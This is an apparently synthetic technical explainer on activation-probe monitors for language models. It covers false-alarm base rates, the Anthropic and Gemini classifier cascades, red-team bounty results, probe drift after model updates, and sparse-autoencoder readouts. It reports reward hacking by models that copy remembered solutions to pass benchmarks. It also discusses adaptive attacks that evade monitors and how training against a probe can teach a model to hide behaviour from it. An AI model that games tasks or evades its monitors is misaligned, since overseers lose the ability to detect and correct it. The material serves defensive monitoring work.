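Blocking a reply partway through may be too late, since the user may have already read the beginning. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as stopped if the monitor flags it at any point during the reply, and they acknowledge that this may underestimate how often attacks succeed.

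### Why most flags are wrong when harm is rare

On a service where one session in 1,000 is bad, a monitor that catches 94% of bad sessions and flags 8.7% of good ones would mostly flag good sessions. Out of 100,000 sessions, 100 would be bad, and the monitor would flag 94 of them, along with 8,691 of the 99,900 good sessions. Only 94 of the 8,785 flags would be correct, so an operator who blocked every flagged session would end about 92 legitimate sessions for each bad one.

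The same calculation is shorter in terms of odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (catch rate / false positive rate)

= (1/999) × (0.94/0.087) ≈ 1/92

A flag raises the odds that a session is bad about 11-fold. This is substantial evidence, but it isn't enough when the odds start at 1 to 999. For half the flags to be correct at the same catch rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.094%, about 93 times lower.

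On a large service, a false positive rate of 8.7% would produce more false alarms than human reviewers can handle. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) mentions an Anthropic investigation that involved 481 million transcripts. If nearly all of those transcripts were harmless, that rate would produce about 42 million false flags.

The same monitor would be more reliable where bad cases are common. If half of all sessions are bad, a monitor with a 94% catch rate and an 8.7% false positive rate is right in 92% of its flags. Bad cases were at least that common in Goodfire's study of reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the task as intended, for example by copying a remembered solution. Three open models did this in 50% to 96% of attempts on three benchmarks for AI agents. A high share of correct flags on a benchmark is therefore a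 poor guide to the share on public traffic unless harmful cases are equally common in both.

Goodfire's monitor checks the model's activations for a particular direction. The researchers computed this direction from simple synthetic code examples as a difference in means, which is the average activation on examples with a property minus the average on examples without it. To find out what the direction represents, they looked for the internet text that scored highest on it. One passage was about computers designed to do well only on speed tests, and another was about an image-translation program that cheated by hiding information. Neither resembles a coding exercise, so the direction probably captures more than a quirk of the training examples, but two selected passages can't show how often it also responds to unrelated text.

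The researchers report that their probes caught some reward hacking that monitors reading the chain of thought had missed. They propose using the probes in training, where a flag could pause a run or lead engineers to a task that can't be completed honestly. A single monitor may be enough for that purpose, because bad cases are common and false alarms don't affect users as they do on public traffic, where harmful requests are also rare.

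### How a second monitor reduces false alarms

In the example, a second monitor that reads only the flagged sessions receives one bad session in every 93, instead of one in 1,000. If it catches 90% of those bad sessions and flags 0.5% of the good ones, it leaves about 85 correct flags and 43 false ones, so about two in three flags are correct. Together, the two monitors catch 85% of bad sessions and flag 0.04% of good ones, and the second, more expensive monitor reads fewer than 9% of all sessions.

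This calculation assumes that the second monitor flags only 0.5% of the sessions the first monitor wrongly flagged. Those sessions are unusual and may trigger any monitor. If the second monitor flags 5% of them instead, there are 435 false flags and only 16% of all flags are correct. Operators therefore need to measure the second monitor's error rate on escalated cases, because its rate on ordinary traffic probably understates it.

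A second monitor helps most when its mistakes differ from those of the first. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* describes probes that detect high-stakes conversations about as well as medium-sized language models do, with about a million times less computing. A post with the same title adds that probes and language models worked better in a cascade than either did alone. It also describes a false alarm in which a probe flagged a remark about taking a food delivery through an emergency exit. The word "emergency" may have raised the score, and a language model has a good chance of recognising the remark as trivial.

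A second monitor can't catch cases that the first one misses. In the example, six bad sessions never reach the second monitor, which then misses nine more. Designers therefore set the first monitor's threshold low. For an earlier cascade that had no probe, Cunningham and colleagues chose a threshold at which the first monitor flagged the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming. A threshold chosen this way protects against known kinds of attack, but an attack that the first monitor scores below the threshold still gets through.

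### Two thresholds in the Gemini cascade

Kramár and colleagues use a rule with two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, for a probe score p:

- if p ≤ τ₁, let the prompt through
- if τ₁ < p < τ₂, ask a language model and follow its verdict
- if p ≥ τ₂, flag the prompt

With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.95, for instance, the monitor passes a prompt that scores 0.05 and flags one that scores 0.99, without consulting the language model. It sends a prompt that scores 0.6 to the language model. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more prompts to the language model, which takes more compute.

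This cascade had a lower weighted error on the test data than either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. It can outperform Flash because Flash misclassifies some prompts that the probe classifies correctly and with confidence. However, the researchers warn that the error bars are wide, so the advantage over Flash alone may be due to chance. The cost saving is much larger and doesn't depend on a small difference in error rates.

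In one comparison by Kramár and colleagues, the cascade sends 8% of prompts to Flash. They also write that a cascade can beat Flash at about 1/50 (2%) of its cost. Unless the prompts sent to Flash were much shorter than average, running it on 8% of prompts would cost roughly 8% as much as running it on all of them, so the two figures probably refer to different threshold settings.

The researchers also say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps changing the prompt in response to the system. A cascade can reach accuracy close to a language model's, or slightly better, with much less computing, but it doesn't remove weaknesses that the probe and the language model share.

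### Anthropic's production cascade

Anthropic's newest system, which Cunningham and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses one threshold to decide whether to escalate and a combined score to decide whether to block. A linear probe scores the exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its reply. When the score passes the threshold, a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads both the prompt and the reply so far. The system then computes

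final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

from the raw scores, before the sigmoid function. If the probe's score is 2.0 and the classifier's is −3.0, the final score is −0.25, which the sigmoid converts to 0.44. If the classifier's score is 1.0, the final score is 1.55, or 0.82 after conversion. In the Gemini cascade, the language model's verdict replaces the probe's score in uncertain cases. Here the probe's score still counts for slightly more than half, but the system never blocks an exchange before the classifier has read it.

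In the test on stored attacks that favoured combining the two monitors, the researchers chose the best weights and measured the result on the same attacks, so the combination looks somewhat better than it would on new ones. Equal weights did nearly as well, so the advantage doesn't depend on choosing the weights precisely.

The table compares this system with three earlier ones. Computing figures are relative to the last-generation system, and high-risk vulnerabilities are attacks that got detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions.

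| System | Model it protected in red-teaming | Computing | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation, separate classifiers for prompts and replies | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers, no probe | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
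| Cascade with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

#### Computing costs

Using a probe in place of the small language model cut the cascade's compute about eightfold. The small model read all the traffic, using about a third of the compute the larger classifier would have needed, and the larger classifier read about 10% of it. If running the larger classifier on everything takes 1 unit of compute, that cascade took 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The probe takes almost no compute and escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, which brings the total down to about 0.055. The calculation assumes that escalated exchanges are about as long as others. If they are longer, the saving is smaller.

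In the earlier test on stored exchanges, the researchers found that a probe could reduce the larger classifier's compute by a factor of 100 compared with running it on everything, with fewer successful attacks. Escalating 5.5% of live traffic reduces it by a factor of about 18. The smaller figure is a better guide for an operator because it reflects the mix of requests users actually send.

Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, estimates that the new system would add about 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic. The company's first such system added 23.7%.

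#### Flags on live traffic

In the shadow deployment of December 2025, the probe escalated about 55,000 of every million exchanges, and the complete system flagged about 500. The second stage cleared about 99% of the exchanges the probe escalated. Without it, the probe would have blocked 110 times as many exchanges as the complete system flagged, at the same threshold. The second stage is how the system fixes the base-rate problem, although we can't tell from these figures how many of the 500 flags were correct.

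Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, whereas the paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system flagged. Even so, if nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate can't be much higher than 0.05%, even if every flag is wrong.

The cascade without a probe refused 0.036% of traffic, so the newest system flagged about 40% more. The probe may not be the reason, because the two figures come from different months and different Claude models, whose users may ask different questions. According to the paper, its refusal rates come from the first week after each system's launch, but the newest system's figure comes from a month in which it enforced nothing. A fair comparison would run both cascades on the same traffic.

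### Whether the probe made the system harder to break

The newest system has the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities in the comparison, but one finding is very little to base a rate on. If vulnerabilities turned up at random at a constant rate, the number found would follow a Poisson distribution:

P(k findings) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

where λ is the expected number. The cascade without a probe had 0.00878 findings per thousand attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.74 findings on average, and the chance of one or none is 0.176 + 0.306, or 48%. The result for the newest system is therefore about what one would expect if the probe had made no difference to robustness. Even a perfect record would have been weak evidence, since the chance of no findings at all is 18%.

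The comparison with the last-generation system is more favourable. At that system's rate of 0.01871 per thousand, the expected number of findings is 3.70 and the chance of one or none is 12%, which suggests an improvement but doesn't establish one. Both calculations treat the older rates as exact, although those rates also come from small numbers of findings. Allowing for this raises the chance to about 51% in the earlier comparison and 15% in this one.

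For one finding in 198,000 attempts, the 95% confidence interval (the range of rates reasonably compatible with the result) runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 findings per thousand attempts. That range includes the rates of all four systems. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the attempts aren't independent. One person may submit thousands of variations on the same idea, and a single skilled attacker can change the total.

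The tests also differed in ways that could have affected the rates. The protected models were different, though Cunningham and colleagues argue that a system's robustness depends mostly on its classifiers. For the two cascades, they replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with marking criteria, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. These changes should have helped or motivated attackers, which would make the low rates more impressive. But participants also no longer had to spend credits on each attempt. If this encouraged casual attempts, it would lower the rates without making the system stronger.

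Discovery times don't settle the matter either. The only high-risk attack on the newest system took 30 hours to develop. The fastest attack on each of the other three systems took less time, but this comparison favours a system with only one successful attack, because its fastest attack is also its slowest. The mean development time for the cascade without a probe was 33 hours. In the bounty programme, no attack got either cascade to answer all eight questions in substantial detail, while four attacks did so against the last-generation system and one against the single exchange classifier.

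The cost saving is therefore better established than the gain in robustness. An eightfold reduction follows from the share of traffic that each classifier reads, and a month of live traffic supports it. A system that is about as hard to break and costs an eighth as much already gives an operator good reason to use a probe. The saving makes it affordable to protect all traffic and leaves money for other safeguards.

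### Probes in other deployed systems

A buyer can't tell from Anthropic's and Google's results which cascade is better, because the probes work differently and the systems cover different subjects. *AI safety at the frontier*, a series of research summaries, notes in its January 2026 paper highlights that Anthropic's system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Google's covers cyberattacks, which it considers more difficult. Kramár and colleagues explain that harmful cybersecurity requests closely resemble valuable defensive work and somewhat resemble ordinary coding. The same false positive rate is therefore harder to achieve for cyberattacks, and the users wrongly blocked may be people who protect computer systems.

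Kramár and colleagues call the deployment of their probes in Google's Gemini successful. *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (Booth, 2026) reports that Anthropic also uses probes as guardrails, to flag potential problems before an answer reaches the user.

Activation probes are one of four layers in the detection system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) describes the system, which OpenAI made public on 29 October 2026. A language model also reviews the conversation and the chain of thought, an investigating agent reconstructs the case, and for sensitive work the system compares the findings with network logs. The later layers provide evidence that a probe score lacks, such as which actions the agent took and whether it contacted an outside computer.

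Cunningham and colleagues, drawing on documents published in 2025, describe an OpenAI safeguard for public users whose first stage does not use activations. A fast classifier checks whether the text is about biology, and the system runs a second monitor, which takes more compute, only if it is. A topic filter can escalate a harmless biology question as readily as a dangerous one, so the second monitor has to do almost all the work of telling them apart. Anthropic's probe screens for harmful exchanges from the start, which should leave fewer harmless ones for the second stage to check.

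Probes can also help protect personal data. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a system that detects such data for AI agents at Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Its probes read the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of raw activations. Goodfire trained them on synthetic data and found that they generalized to real data much better than other probes did. Goodfire's probes also performed about as well as language models used for the same task, at far lower cost. Personal data is easier for a probe to detect than a disguised attack, because most users who type a name or an address aren't trying to hide it from the monitor.

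## Keeping monitors accurate after deployment

A probe's weights stay the same after launch, but the activations it reads can change. New users bring new kinds of requests, engineers fine-tune or replace the model, and the serving software may run it with different numerical precision, hardware or batch sizes. The probe returns a score for any activations it receives, so it produces no error message when it no longer fits the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists keeping monitoring signals up to date as an unsolved problem that becomes harder as models and users change together.

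### How a monitor fails without an error

Suppose that before the sigmoid, harmless requests have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0, harmful requests have a mean of 4.37, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3.09 then catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If an update adds 0.5 to every score, the false positive rate rises nearly fivefold, to 0.48%. If it subtracts 0.5, the catch rate falls to 78%. Neither change affects AUROC, because the order of the scores stays the same, so a team that tracks only AUROC wouldn't notice either one.

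New traffic can reduce a monitor's accuracy more than this, even when the model stays the same. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) set each probe's threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a public test set. With the same thresholds, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts from OR-Bench, another public test set.

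A probe's confidence, the probability it assigns to its prediction, is a poor warning that its accuracy has dropped. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a whole text) read by a toxicity classifier. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, about the level of guessing, but mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73.

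Their experiment provides less evidence about how often real updates break probes, because the noise was simulated and was much larger than the researchers suggest. They equate a noise level of 0.02 with a turn of about 1°. But independent noise of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions has a length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.60, which turns an embedding of length 1 by about 31°.

### Rounding, batch size and precision

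Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, the number format bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits and can't represent 257. If a computer rounds to this format at every step, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Inference servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can affect the order in which a GPU adds numbers. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different activations at busy and quiet times.

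In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (September 2026), Alizishaan Khatri measured how much changes in batch size and number format affect probes. He ran three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in float32, float16 and bfloat16. He trained 768 probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. He trained each probe on activations from one batch size and format, then tested it on all the others.

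In bfloat16, changing only the batch size typically moved the activations by 0.5% to 1.3% of their length. The movement was about eight times smaller in float16, which keeps three more binary digits. On prompts, these changes left a probe's accuracy unchanged in 74% of 1,392 comparisons and never moved it by more than 0.47 percentage points.

Accuracy can stay the same while individual decisions change, since a new mistake on one case can offset a correction on another. Khatri therefore compared the same probe's decisions on the same cases across pairs of runs. The table groups the results by which token the probe read.

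| Token the probe reads | Correlation of scores between runs | Average change in accuracy (points) | Verdicts that flipped, all cases | Flipped where both runs wrote the same text | Flipped where the texts differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 1.000 | 0.04 | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th token of the reply | 0.990 | 0.18 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th token of the reply | 0.978 | 0.23 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
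| 20th token of the reply | 0.961 | 0.31 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Most of the flips in replies happened because the model wrote different words. When two possible next tokens have nearly equal probabilities, a rounding difference can decide which one the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the reply. In bfloat16, changing the batch size changed the first token in 2.1% of cases, and by the 20th token the two runs had different tokens in 25%. In float32, changing the batch size changed no tokens and flipped none of 201,960 verdicts.

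The flips went about equally in both directions. At the 20th token, 6,671 verdicts changed from negative to positive and 6,813 from positive to negative, while AUROC moved by at most 0.05 percentage points. Khatri infers that the flips affected only the few cases with scores within rounding distance of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, for instance, rounding might lower a request's score from 0.8003 to 0.7998 and let it through, but a request that scored 0.95 would still be blocked.

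Accuracy on prompts differed by at most 0.38 percentage points between runs on different types of GPU, and by at most 0.47 between runs on the same type. However, every change of GPU came with a change of precision, so the study can't isolate the effect of hardware.

These results are reassuring for probes that read prompts, but safety monitors may be affected more. They usually run at low false positive rates on harder cases, where more scores may lie near the threshold. Production servers also use larger batches than the study did.

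One setting, float16, failed completely because it can't hold numbers above 65,504. Gemma's activations overflowed, and every value recorded from the middle of the model onwards became "not a number". In most programming languages, comparing such a value with a threshold returns false, so a monitor that blocks only when the score exceeds the threshold would let every request through. Khatri recommends detecting invalid activations and refusing to use them.

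### Fine-tuned, compressed and replaced models

Updates to the model itself can do more lasting damage to a monitor's accuracy. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, or requests a model should refuse. Duan then tested the same probes after twelve kinds of update, covering 2,520 combinations with six layers and five training samples for each probe.

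Some updates quantized the model, storing its numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. QLoRA applies LoRA to a quantized model.

| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, general 8-bit and 4-bit | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
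| Quantization, weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, added while the model runs | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the model | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization, unlike fine-tuning, is designed to keep a model's outputs the same, and in this test it also kept the activations close enough for the probes to work. Merging fine-tuning's added weights into the model made almost no difference, so the damage came from the weights themselves and not from how the server applied them.

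Personal data, which Goodfire's probes detect for Rakuten, was the most fragile property. Quantization caused only 16 large drops in the whole study, so at least 82% of the personal-data combinations must have had a large drop after fine-tuning. This may be partly because two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the model to remove personal data from text, which directly changes how it processes such data.

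AUROC understates the effect on a monitor set to raise few false alarms. For harmful requests, the median fall in AUROC was 0.024, but the median catch rate at a 1% false positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. The 10-point figure is rough because each test set had at most about 150 harmless cases, so one or two of them determined the threshold.

Tsatsos found much less damage from heavier training. He trained probes on four base models, which have only learned to predict text, and applied them to two successors of each. The successors were the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its stronger model R1. On XSTest, the probes' AUROC was 0.878 to 0.931 on the base models and changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the successors.

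This happened even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17° to 35°. A probe's score is a weighted sum, so it responds only to movement along its own weights. If the scores of each class are normally distributed with the same spread, the distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is

d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If the rotation were the only cause of loss, a turn by an angle θ would leave a share cos θ of this distance. For a 30° turn that is 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 only to 0.90. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the distance that newly trained probes achieved, more than the angles alone would predict.

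The two studies are more consistent than they seem. Duan also used XSTest, for the probe that detects requests a model should refuse. That probe was the most stable of the four, with large drops in only 7.9% of combinations. Tsatsos also chose a good layer for each model, while Duan's totals include all six layers tested. A probe for an easily separated property, at a well-chosen layer, may still work after an update that ruins other probes on the same model.

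Even the stable probes would have needed new thresholds. At the default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench prompts that sound alarming but are harmless on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled models.

### A maintenance routine

These results suggest treating the model, probe, threshold and serving settings as one version, and retesting them whenever any of them changes. If a new generation of models has a different number of layers or longer activation vectors, the old probe's weights no longer fit, and engineers have to train a new probe.

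#### Run a fixed reference set at every release

The reference set is a stored collection of labelled cases that engineers never use for training. It should include ordinary requests, harmless requests that resemble attacks, and examples of each kind of harm the monitor is meant to catch, with both short and very long prompts. Engineers run each new release on the set, using the production batch sizes and numerical precision, and compare its catch rates, false positive rates and individual verdicts with the previous release's. If a probe reads replies, they should store the replies too, so that both versions score the same words.

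The number of harmless cases limits how precisely the test can measure the false positive rate. At a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 harmless cases produce about ten false alarms, give or take three. With 1,000 cases, the expected number is one, so the result depends on whether a single case scores above the threshold.

Duan recommends testing probes after every fine-tuning and spot-checking them after quantization. A team with many probes can use predicted damage to decide which to test first. Duan trained a model to make this prediction from information available before the update, such as the layer and the probe's original accuracy. When 30% of the combinations could be retested, choosing them with this model caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large accuracy drops than choosing them with the best simple lookup table.

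#### Track scores on live traffic

Operators can detect changes in what users ask for, which a fixed reference set can't reveal, by recording each day's distribution of scores and the share of traffic above each threshold. If a probe usually escalates 5.5% of a million daily exchanges, chance alone rarely moves that share by more than 0.05 percentage points. A rise to 6% therefore has some other cause, although it may be harmless, such as the start of a school term.

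People then have to label a sample to find out whether the error rates have changed. A purely random sample is inefficient because missed attacks are rare, so reviewers can take extra cases from just below the threshold. They still need some random cases, since an unfamiliar attack may score very low.

Without such checks, a change can go unnoticed for days. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), an analysis of silent failures in AI systems, describes a case from March 2023 in which GPT-4's behaviour changed without an announced update. Reports on a developer forum revealed the change about a week after it began, and no production alert had fired.

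#### Reset the threshold, realign or retrain

If AUROC has not dropped but the error rates have changed, a new threshold is enough. Engineers run the monitor on a new set of harmless cases with the updated model, set the threshold so that it flags only the permitted share of them, and then check how many harmful cases the monitor still catches.

If AUROC has fallen, they can first try realignment, which needs no new labels. They run the same prompts through the old and new models and fit a matrix A that maps each new activation x′ close to the old one, x:

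A·x′ ≈ x, so the repaired score is w·(A·x′) + b

For a linear probe, this is equivalent to replacing w with Aᵀw, so the repair adds no computation to live requests, but it requires the old model or its saved activations on those prompts. In a smaller test of 216 combinations, Duan found 111 that needed repair, and realignment fixed all of them by the study's criteria. For personal data, it restored AUROC to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. These figures don't show whether the old threshold worked again, so engineers should still reset it.

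Retraining is necessary if realignment fails, or if red-teamers or reviewers find a kind of harm missing from the training data. In 42 combinations where Duan retrained the probe on the updated model, retraining recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The updated models still represented the property, but in a direction that the old probe's weights no longer matched.

#### Plan for an unavailable monitor

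A crashed monitor raises no alarms, so on a dashboard it can look like a working monitor that has found nothing harmful. Operators can detect a crash by sending a few known harmful test requests through the live system every hour and checking that the monitor flags them. The serving software should also treat a missing or invalid score as a fault, not as a low score.

The system then needs a rule for requests that have no valid score. It can let them through without protection, refuse them and turn away legitimate users, or send every request to a text classifier. In Anthropic's cascade, the last option would require about 18 times the classifier's usual capacity. An operator without that much spare capacity might refuse requests on the most dangerous subjects and use a small text filter for the rest.

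#### Keep records that an auditor can use

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, set out 44 requirements for checking whether evidence supports a claim that a system is robust. They drew most of these from 74 publications and surveyed 128 practitioners about the requirements. They count monitoring outputs, logs, test results and documentation as audit evidence. They also warn that evidence can go out of date when the production data, the model or the deployment conditions change; the same changes call for retesting a probe.

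The paper defines a robustness claim as one that specifies the system, the behaviour it will maintain, the conditions under which it will do so and the acceptance criteria. For a probe, a claim might be that version 5 catches at least 90% of harmful requests in the reference set and flags at most 0.1% of harmless ones when run in bfloat16 with a threshold of 0.8. For an auditor to check this, the operator has to log the model and probe versions, the threshold, the serving settings and each request's raw score, because the verdict alone doesn't show how close a request came to the threshold.

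The practitioners also prompted the researchers to add a requirement on external components and supply chains. This matters for operators who get their model or serving software from another company, because a supplier's update can change the model's activations. The survey measured whether practitioners agreed with the requirements, but nobody has yet tested whether audits that follow them find more faults.

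### Training a model against its monitor

A team with a working monitor may want to reward the model during training for keeping the monitor's score low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns against a version of this for chain-of-thought monitors, because models that learn to write harmless-looking reasoning can learn misleading behaviour.

The same problem can arise with a probe. Suppose engineers train a model to minimize

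task loss + λ × probe score

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can lower the score by no longer doing what the probe was meant to detect. It can also lower it by continuing to do so while its activations move away from the probe's weights. Both reduce the loss, and nothing in the formula favours the first. If the second happens, the number of flags falls and the training appears to have worked, although the probe has stopped detecting the behaviour.

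Ordinary fine-tuning may shift activations away from a probe by accident, but training that uses the probe's score as a target can reward that shift directly. Realignment might not undo the shift in that case, since Duan's study tested only updates that didn't train on the score.

Goodfire proposes pausing a training run or repairing a faulty task when a probe flags reward hacking. This carries less risk because the probe's score never enters the loss. However, if engineers run many versions and keep the one with the fewest flags, they still create some pressure towards models that evade the probe. They can check for this by using a second monitor that plays no part in training or selection, and by testing the model's behaviour directly. Even well-maintained activation monitors need other safeguards, because determined users or models can sometimes evade them.

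## Readouts that help engineers find faults

A working monitor can alert an operator to a bad case, but its alarm doesn't show what went wrong. Suppose the coding assistant from the earlier example restarts the web server without reading its error log, and a probe flags the step. The engineer who investigates has only the probe's score. The model may have overlooked the log, assumed that it already knew the cause, or learned from faulty training data to skip such checks, and each of these problems needs a different repair.

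A readout describes part of the model's internal state in a form a person can understand, such as a list of labelled features, a short logical rule or a paragraph of text. It rarely proves what caused a fault, but it can suggest a cause for engineers to test by other means.

### How a sparse autoencoder produces labelled features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes one activation and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes

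z = φ(W₁h + b₁)

where h is the activation, W₁ and b₁ are learned weights and constants, and φ sets low values to zero. Each entry of z shows how strongly one feature is active. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. In the standard version, training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstructed activation. The second penalizes active features, so most entries of z are zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a less faithful reconstruction.

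Suppose an activation is (2.0, 1.0) and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and subtracts 0.5, which gives 1.5, 0.5 and −1.5. It then sets the negative value to zero. With b₂ = (0.4, 0.4), the decoder returns (1.9, 0.9), close to the original. Real dictionaries are far larger. Those used in *GateWatch* have about 16,000 features for activations of 3,584 numbers.

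The features have no names at this point. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) describe a common way to label them. They collect the passages on which a feature is most active, ask a language model to summarize what the passages have in common, and compare the summary with Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. Because the label is based on the feature's strongest activations, it may not fit the weaker ones that make up much of the feature's activity.

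### A test on missed tool calls

Tatsat and Shater, who work at Barclays, used SAE features to monitor AI agents as they decide whether to call a tool. Their system takes activations at several layers, averages them over the 32 tokens before each step, converts the averages to SAE features, and feeds selected features to a linear probe. The probe estimates whether the step needs a tool. If the probe predicts that it does and the agent is about to answer without one, a monitor could pause the agent or send the case to a reviewer.

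The researchers trained the probe on recorded agent runs from NVIDIA's Nemotron function-calling data set and tested it on 760 other runs. In those runs, the open model GPT-OSS 20B failed to call a tool in 34.2% of the steps that needed one. The probe flagged about three quarters of these 343 missed calls. In a separate test, it flagged about the same share of all steps that needed a tool (760 of 1,027), so the signal seems to be about as strong when the model fails to call a needed tool as when it calls one.

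In the same separate test, the probe also flagged 225 of the 966 steps that needed no tool, or 23%. Based on the published rates, the 760 runs contain about 865 steps where the agent correctly made no call. If the probe flagged 23% of those too, it would raise about 200 false alarms and about 260 correct ones. A flag would then be right about 56% of the time, compared with 28% for a randomly chosen step without a call. That helps an engineer decide which steps of a failed run to examine first, but a monitor that paused the agent at every flag would often interrupt it unnecessarily.

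The feature labels show what the probe may be responding to. For GPT-OSS, the features most associated with tool use have labels such as "mathematical expressions, numbers" and "legal and formal language". The probe may therefore be detecting numerical content, which often calls for a calculator or a data lookup, rather than the model's own decision to use a tool. An engineer could test this with prompts that contain many numbers but need no tool. The engineer wouldn't get the idea for that test from the score of a probe on raw activations.

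Tatsat and Shater also set the most influential features to zero and ran the probe again. Removing ten features changed four of ten decisions for GPT-OSS, while removing 200 changed only one of ten for Gemma 3 27B. They acknowledge that this shows which features the probe relies on, not which ones the model uses to decide. With only ten decisions per model, the difference between the models is uncertain.

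### Sparse features compared with raw activations

Tatsat and Shater trained a second set of probes on the raw activations. The table compares the two sets, with all figures in percent. The training data for both sets did not include the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) benchmark.

| Test | GPT-OSS, SAE features | GPT-OSS, raw | Gemma, SAE features | Gemma, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
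| Nemotron, whether a step needs a tool | 75.3 | 81.8 | 71.4 | 81.0 |
| Nemotron, risk level of the tool call | 90.3 | 94.0 | 88.5 | 96.3 |
| BFCL, whether a step needs a tool | 87.6 | 84.7 | 77.7 | 81.9 |
| BFCL, risk level of the tool call | 46.6 | 52.2 | 43.7 | 52.9 |

On familiar data, raw activations did better in every comparison, by 4 to 10 percentage points. The high scores for risk are less impressive than they look. For GPT-OSS, 876 of the 987 tool calls in the SAE probe's test were low-risk, so a monitor that always answered "low" would score 88.8%. The SAE probe did find 49 of the 69 high-risk calls, whereas that monitor would find none.

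Tatsat and Shater take the BFCL results as evidence that the tool-need probe transfers to a new benchmark. But the error rates they report for the two models imply that about 88% of the BFCL steps need a tool, so a monitor that flagged every step would agree with the correct answers as often as the best probe in the table. The models' main fault on this benchmark was calling tools unnecessarily. GPT-OSS called a tool in 56.3% of the steps that needed none, and Gemma did so in 98.5%. The overall agreement doesn't show how many of these calls a probe would have caught. The risk probe had clearer problems. In one simulated trading session, it rated all five steps high-risk, including two that only looked up information.

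*GateWatch* cites a broader comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) on 113 data sets, in which SAE probes also did not consistently beat probes on raw activations for detection. One exception is the personal-data detector that Goodfire built for Rakuten, where SAE probes transferred best from synthetic to real data. An operator can combine the two kinds of probe because both use the same activations. A raw probe can raise the alarm, and the system can compute SAE features only for flagged cases, when someone needs an explanation.

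### Whether the model uses a feature

A feature can be active without affecting the answer, so researchers have to test its effect by removing it from the model's activations and seeing whether the output changes. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) makes this test the third of five stages. The researcher states in advance what would count as a finding, extracts candidate features, removes them to test their effect, repeats the tests on changed inputs, and measures how the features would perform as monitors.

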